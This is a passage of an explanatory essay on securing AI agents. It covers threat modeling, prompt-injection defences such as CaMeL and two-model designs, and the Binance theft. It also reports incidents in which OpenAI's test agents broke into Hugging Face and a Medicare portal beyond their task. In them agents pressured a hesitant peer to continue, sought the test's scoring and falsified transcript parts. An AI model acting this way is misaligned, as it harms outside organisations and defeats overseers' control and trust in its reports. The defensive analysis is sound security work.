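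These agents had their own accounts, but that didn't help because the models largely decided who could use them. A mail tool that opened the owner's messages only after the owner had logged in would have blocked the request for the 124 records, however persuasive the researcher was. Companies already apply this sort of check to people. A bank clerk may be able to see every customer's balance, but has to verify a caller's identity before reading one out.

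The experiment can't show how often a company's agents would fail like this, because Shapira and colleagues were only looking for examples of failure. They also let the agents use tools without restriction and gave some agents administrator rights on their machines, which few companies would do with an agent that strangers can contact.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejects the accusation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on 3 November.

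In September a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a job "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer. On 20 October the attacker used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise two more engineers' computers. One of those two computers held a token that let its user deploy containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. On 29 October the attacker used credentials stolen from the other to deploy a container and run the script that started the theft. Five of Binance's wallets then sent 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

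Neither Muncaster's article nor the Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack* says what the AI tool was allowed to do or explains how it gave the attacker control of the two computers. If the tool could reach computers that the first engineer couldn't, it was a confused deputy. If it only used access he already had, the attacker might have succeeded without it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company found the old controls inadequate but doesn't show which of these happened. There is no public evidence that the tool was an autonomous agent or that the attacker used prompt injection.

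Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's use of AI. The other steps involved a tampered software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he said "none of it required a model". Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls and was not part of the investigation. But his description fits Binance's account, in which the permission that led to the money came from a token on an engineer's computer.

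On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some employees' permissions during that year's push to adopt AI and would now limit workers to the information their jobs require, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Markstedter had expected companies to open their systems to AI agents, but Binance's push to adopt AI had also given some employees more access.

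## How should companies design and threat-model software that contains agents?

Even after a company limits an agent's access, it still has to work out what the agent might do with the access it has. Security teams usually do this with a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what stops them. SC Media quotes Markstedter telling her audience that they now needed to "threat model an autonomous system." She didn't expect their existing threat models to remain adequate.

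### How a threat model is made

A company might use invoice software that contains no AI. Suppliers upload invoices through a website, a database stores them, a clerk approves them, and a payment system sends the money. The security team starts with the assets, which include the company's money, its suppliers' bank details and its financial records. It then lists plausible attackers, such as a stranger posing as a supplier, a real supplier who bills twice, or a dishonest clerk.

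Next the team draws a diagram of how data moves and marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. At each boundary, the team asks what an attacker could send across and what check would stop it. Anyone can type into the website's form, so the software there accepts only numbers as amounts. The payment system, behind another boundary, rejects any invoice that lacks a clerk's approval. The team then has a list of the routes an attacker could take to each asset and, for each route, either a defence or a decision to accept the risk.

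The method works because the program's code fixes the routes, which stay the same until somebody changes it.

### Why an agent upsets the method

Infosecurity Magazine reports Markstedter's conclusion that threat models "will eventually be turned upside down", but the press accounts give little of her reasoning. Her description of an autonomous system with permission to take nondeterministic actions still implies two problems for anyone drawing a threat-model diagram.

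Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. An agent with ten tools can call them in 100,000 different sequences over five steps and 10 billion over ten, even before counting what each call contains. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a Black Hat talk, Lynch and Harang (2025), two security specialists at the chipmaker NVIDIA, grade software by how much it decides for itself. At the lowest level, the program calls a model once. At level 1, it makes a fixed chain of calls, so its designers know the whole data flow in advance. At level 2, the chain branches depending on the input, but the designers can still trace every path. Level 3 adds loops, which make the number of possible paths grow exponentially.

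The agent also carries data across trust boundaries. Markstedter expected agents to work with both a company's own curated model and the public internet, and asked, "How do we know if these outcomes can be trusted?" In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, another Black Hat talk, Brauchler, who tests AI systems for the security consultancy NCC Group, argued that each part of conventional software inherits its trust from whoever controls it, with the developer at the top. A language model mixes text from several sources, so he concludes that it deserves only as much trust as the least trusted of them. When the invoice agent opens a stranger's email, it becomes about as trustworthy as the stranger but keeps its owner's access. Only the model then separates the stranger's text from the finance drive, and nobody can put a dependable check inside the model.

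A team can still threat-model the system by listing endpoints instead of routes. Brauchler recommends a grid with every source of data the model reads on one side and everything its output can reach on the other. Ten sources and ten destinations make only 100 pairs, however many paths connect them. For each pair, the team asks whether an attacker can write to the source and would want to reach the destination. In the invoice agent's grid, the pairing of supplier email with outgoing mail would stand out. Brauchler also suggests a simpler method, replacing each model in the diagram with an attacker and seeing what the attacker could do.

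### Rejecting agents or making them safe

Markstedter said the industry could either reject all-access agents or make them safe. She seemed to expect the second, since she thought agents needed autonomy to be useful.

But access and autonomy can vary separately. A program that produces a nightly report may read the entire finance database but have no freedom to do anything else, while an agent that browses public websites without its owner's passwords has little access but plenty of freedom. Her claim about usefulness also holds better for some tasks than for others. To list the morning's invoices, a fixed program (level 1 on Lynch and Harang's scale) could fetch each message, have a model extract the amount and due date, and print the results. A disputed invoice is different because what the agent should look up next depends on what it has just found. Lynch and Harang advise companies to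 minimise autonomy wherever possible, and on routine work this may sacrifice very little usefulness.

Industry guidance has settled between her two options. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, describes Meta's proposal that no agent should have all three parts of the lethal trifecta at once. A company that followed this rule would reject all-access agents but could still use autonomous ones. The brief recommends several layers of defence, from model training and filters to fixed limits on access to files, networks and tools that no text in the model's input can override. It also warns that relying on fixed limits alone may make agents less useful than companies want.

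OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. It already had a list for applications built on language models, where prompt injection ranks first. The separate list suggests that OWASP thinks agents need their own guidance.

### Designing for a hijacked model

Lynch and Harang tell designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed. It follows that an attacker can use anything the model can see, and that data from an untrusted source stays untrusted after a model has summarised or rewritten it. The designer then identifies the tools that could do serious damage, traces where untrusted data could reach them, and requires human approval at those points. Lynch and Harang accept that a hijacked model may still give its user false information, and suggest citations and user education to address this.

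Brauchler goes further and keeps untrusted data away from powerful tools altogether. One method is to remove those tools as soon as untrusted data enters the model's input. This is safe but inconvenient, because the invoice agent could no longer send mail after opening the first supplier's message.

Another method is to give two models different privileges. Brauchler's example is a shopping assistant whose user needs a raincoat. A model with few privileges reads the customer reviews and passes on only a product number. The model that can make purchases doesn't receive the reviews, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't reach it. The user also confirms the purchase before it goes through. A planted review can still affect which coat the assistant recommends, but it can't trigger a purchase without the user's approval.

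Human approval also has weaknesses. Brauchler shows a model that asks its user to approve a friend request and then transfers funds, so the confirmation has to display the action that will run, regardless of how the model describes it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through requests may create only an illusion of oversight, and that reviewing each output is impractical when many agents work in parallel. Max Corbridge, an ethical hacker whose company sells security for agents, told SE Radio in 2026 that approval was worth having for irreversible actions but didn't scale. He prioritized least privilege and sandboxing over approval.

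### CaMeL

The most developed version of the two-model approach is CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, and there is no evidence that Markstedter's keynote influenced either. With CaMeL, the invoice agent would work like this:

1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program to fetch the messages, extract the details of each invoice and list those due.
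2. A separate piece of ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. When a step requires reading an email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model returns the supplier, amount and due date. The interpreter stores these values with labels that record where each came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

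An emailed instruction to send out the finance records now fails, because the program contains no such step and the privileged model never reads the instruction. The email can still make the quarantined model report a false amount. The labels deal with part of this problem. If the program includes sending a message, for example, a rule can stop it from sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. But a fraudulent invoice could still appear in the employee's list.

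With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. The program it writes can include branches for different cases, but an email can't add a new branch. A request such as "do whatever the finance director's message asks" is hard to fulfil because the necessary steps are in the message.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with and without injected instructions. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had an interest in that result, and adapting CaMeL to the test may have lowered its score. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*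 (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in earlier AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest.

AgentDojo may also be too easy a test. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which tasks change as the agent works, and compares five defences on both benchmarks. One defence, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo but 53.4% on AgentDyn, while the attackers' success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. The other defences used GPT-4o, now an old model, and completed far fewer tasks than GPT-4o did without a defence.

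CaMeL's guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a colleague a summary. The database contained a malicious instruction, which the coordinator correctly treated as untrusted data but then pasted into its request to the messaging agent. Because the system had no trust boundary between agents, the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

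The researchers propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% to zero matters because, as the applicant case shows, an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. If that trend continues, companies will give up less usefulness for this kind of safety than Markstedter's argument implies.

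### Agents that exceeded their authority without an attacker

All of these designs assume that the danger comes from text someone else wrote, but it can also come from the agents themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

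OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed." Much of the pressure on the agents came from the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents also influenced each other. When one stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, another told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. Messages from other agents can therefore work much like a prompt injection, even when no criminal has written them.

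In an earlier incident, on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that also lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The company did not notify the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," and that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator.

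Markstedter's phrase about nondeterministic actions is broad enough to cover both incidents, but her examples (the poisoned attachment, the doctored image and the malicious download) all require an attacker to prepare something for the agent to find. The closest she came to describing a failure without an attacker was a joke, reported by Channel Futures, that a model of the time "conspires and is completely unpredictable."

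A threat model based only on her cases would leave the agent itself off the list of attackers, although Brauchler's exercise of replacing the model with an attacker would include it. Such a threat model would also protect only the company's own assets, whereas the victims here included another company and a government agency. CaMeL offers limited help because it stops untrusted data from changing the plan but relies on the privileged model to write an acceptable one.

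Both incidents involved unreleased systems with fewer safeguards than a business customer would get. They show what capable agents can do without those safeguards, but provide little evidence of how often an office assistant would behave this way.

### Tools for examining models

Markstedter's own proposals were mostly about understanding the models. As a reverse engineer, she asked the security industry to build equivalents of Ghidra and IDA, programs that help analysts work out what compiled software does. She also recommended following research on explainable AI, which tries to show why a model produces a given output. "You can't find vulnerabilities in a system that you don't fully understand," she said in 2024, according to TechRadar. She wanted security staff to work closely with data scientists because finding the new flaws takes knowledge of both fields. CaMeL, for example, combines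 the two by applying ideas from the 1970s about tracking information to language models.

By 2026 developers had partial tools for inspecting models. The Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers that check a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of an attack. Developers also monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched old chains of thought and found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

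METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These methods help people notice or reconstruct what an agent did. Ghidra lets an analyst study what a program can do without running it, but nothing comparable yet exists for a large model.

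### Do familiar controls still do most of the work?

There is a good case that Markstedter exaggerated the change. Forrester, a research firm, complained in its recap of Black Hat 2026 that AI had crowded out familiar risks, and wrote that "the basics wait patiently." Agents act through existing computers and networks, so they can do more damage when those are insecure. In both OpenAI incidents, the agents got in through ordinary security flaws. Lynch and Harang say that most AI vulnerabilities cause harm only when combined with conventional ones. Their remedies include least privilege, a small attack surface and checks on input and output, all of which are older than language models. Markstedter herself closed the keynote by saying that technology is always evolving and "that part of security isn't new."

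In the same recap, Forrester replies that OpenAI's agents behaved in a way "the designers had not modeled," and that an agent can do harm through a series of steps that do not look malicious individually. It wants security teams to monitor whether an agent's behaviour still matches its authorised goal, though it has a commercial interest in the idea because it is developing a framework for this. Forrester says none of the activity triggered an alert. OpenAI's later account mentions one on 19 July, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

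The Frontier Model Forum divides the problem in a way that is more useful than either extreme. It says models, and the software that manages their planning and memory, fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security wasn't built for, while the computers and tools around them suit conventional controls. Those controls also determine how much damage a failure can do. OpenAI could reconstruct the incident because it had enormous computing power to search its logs. Forrester doubts that most companies could do the same, so limits on what an agent can reach matter more for them than for the company that built it.
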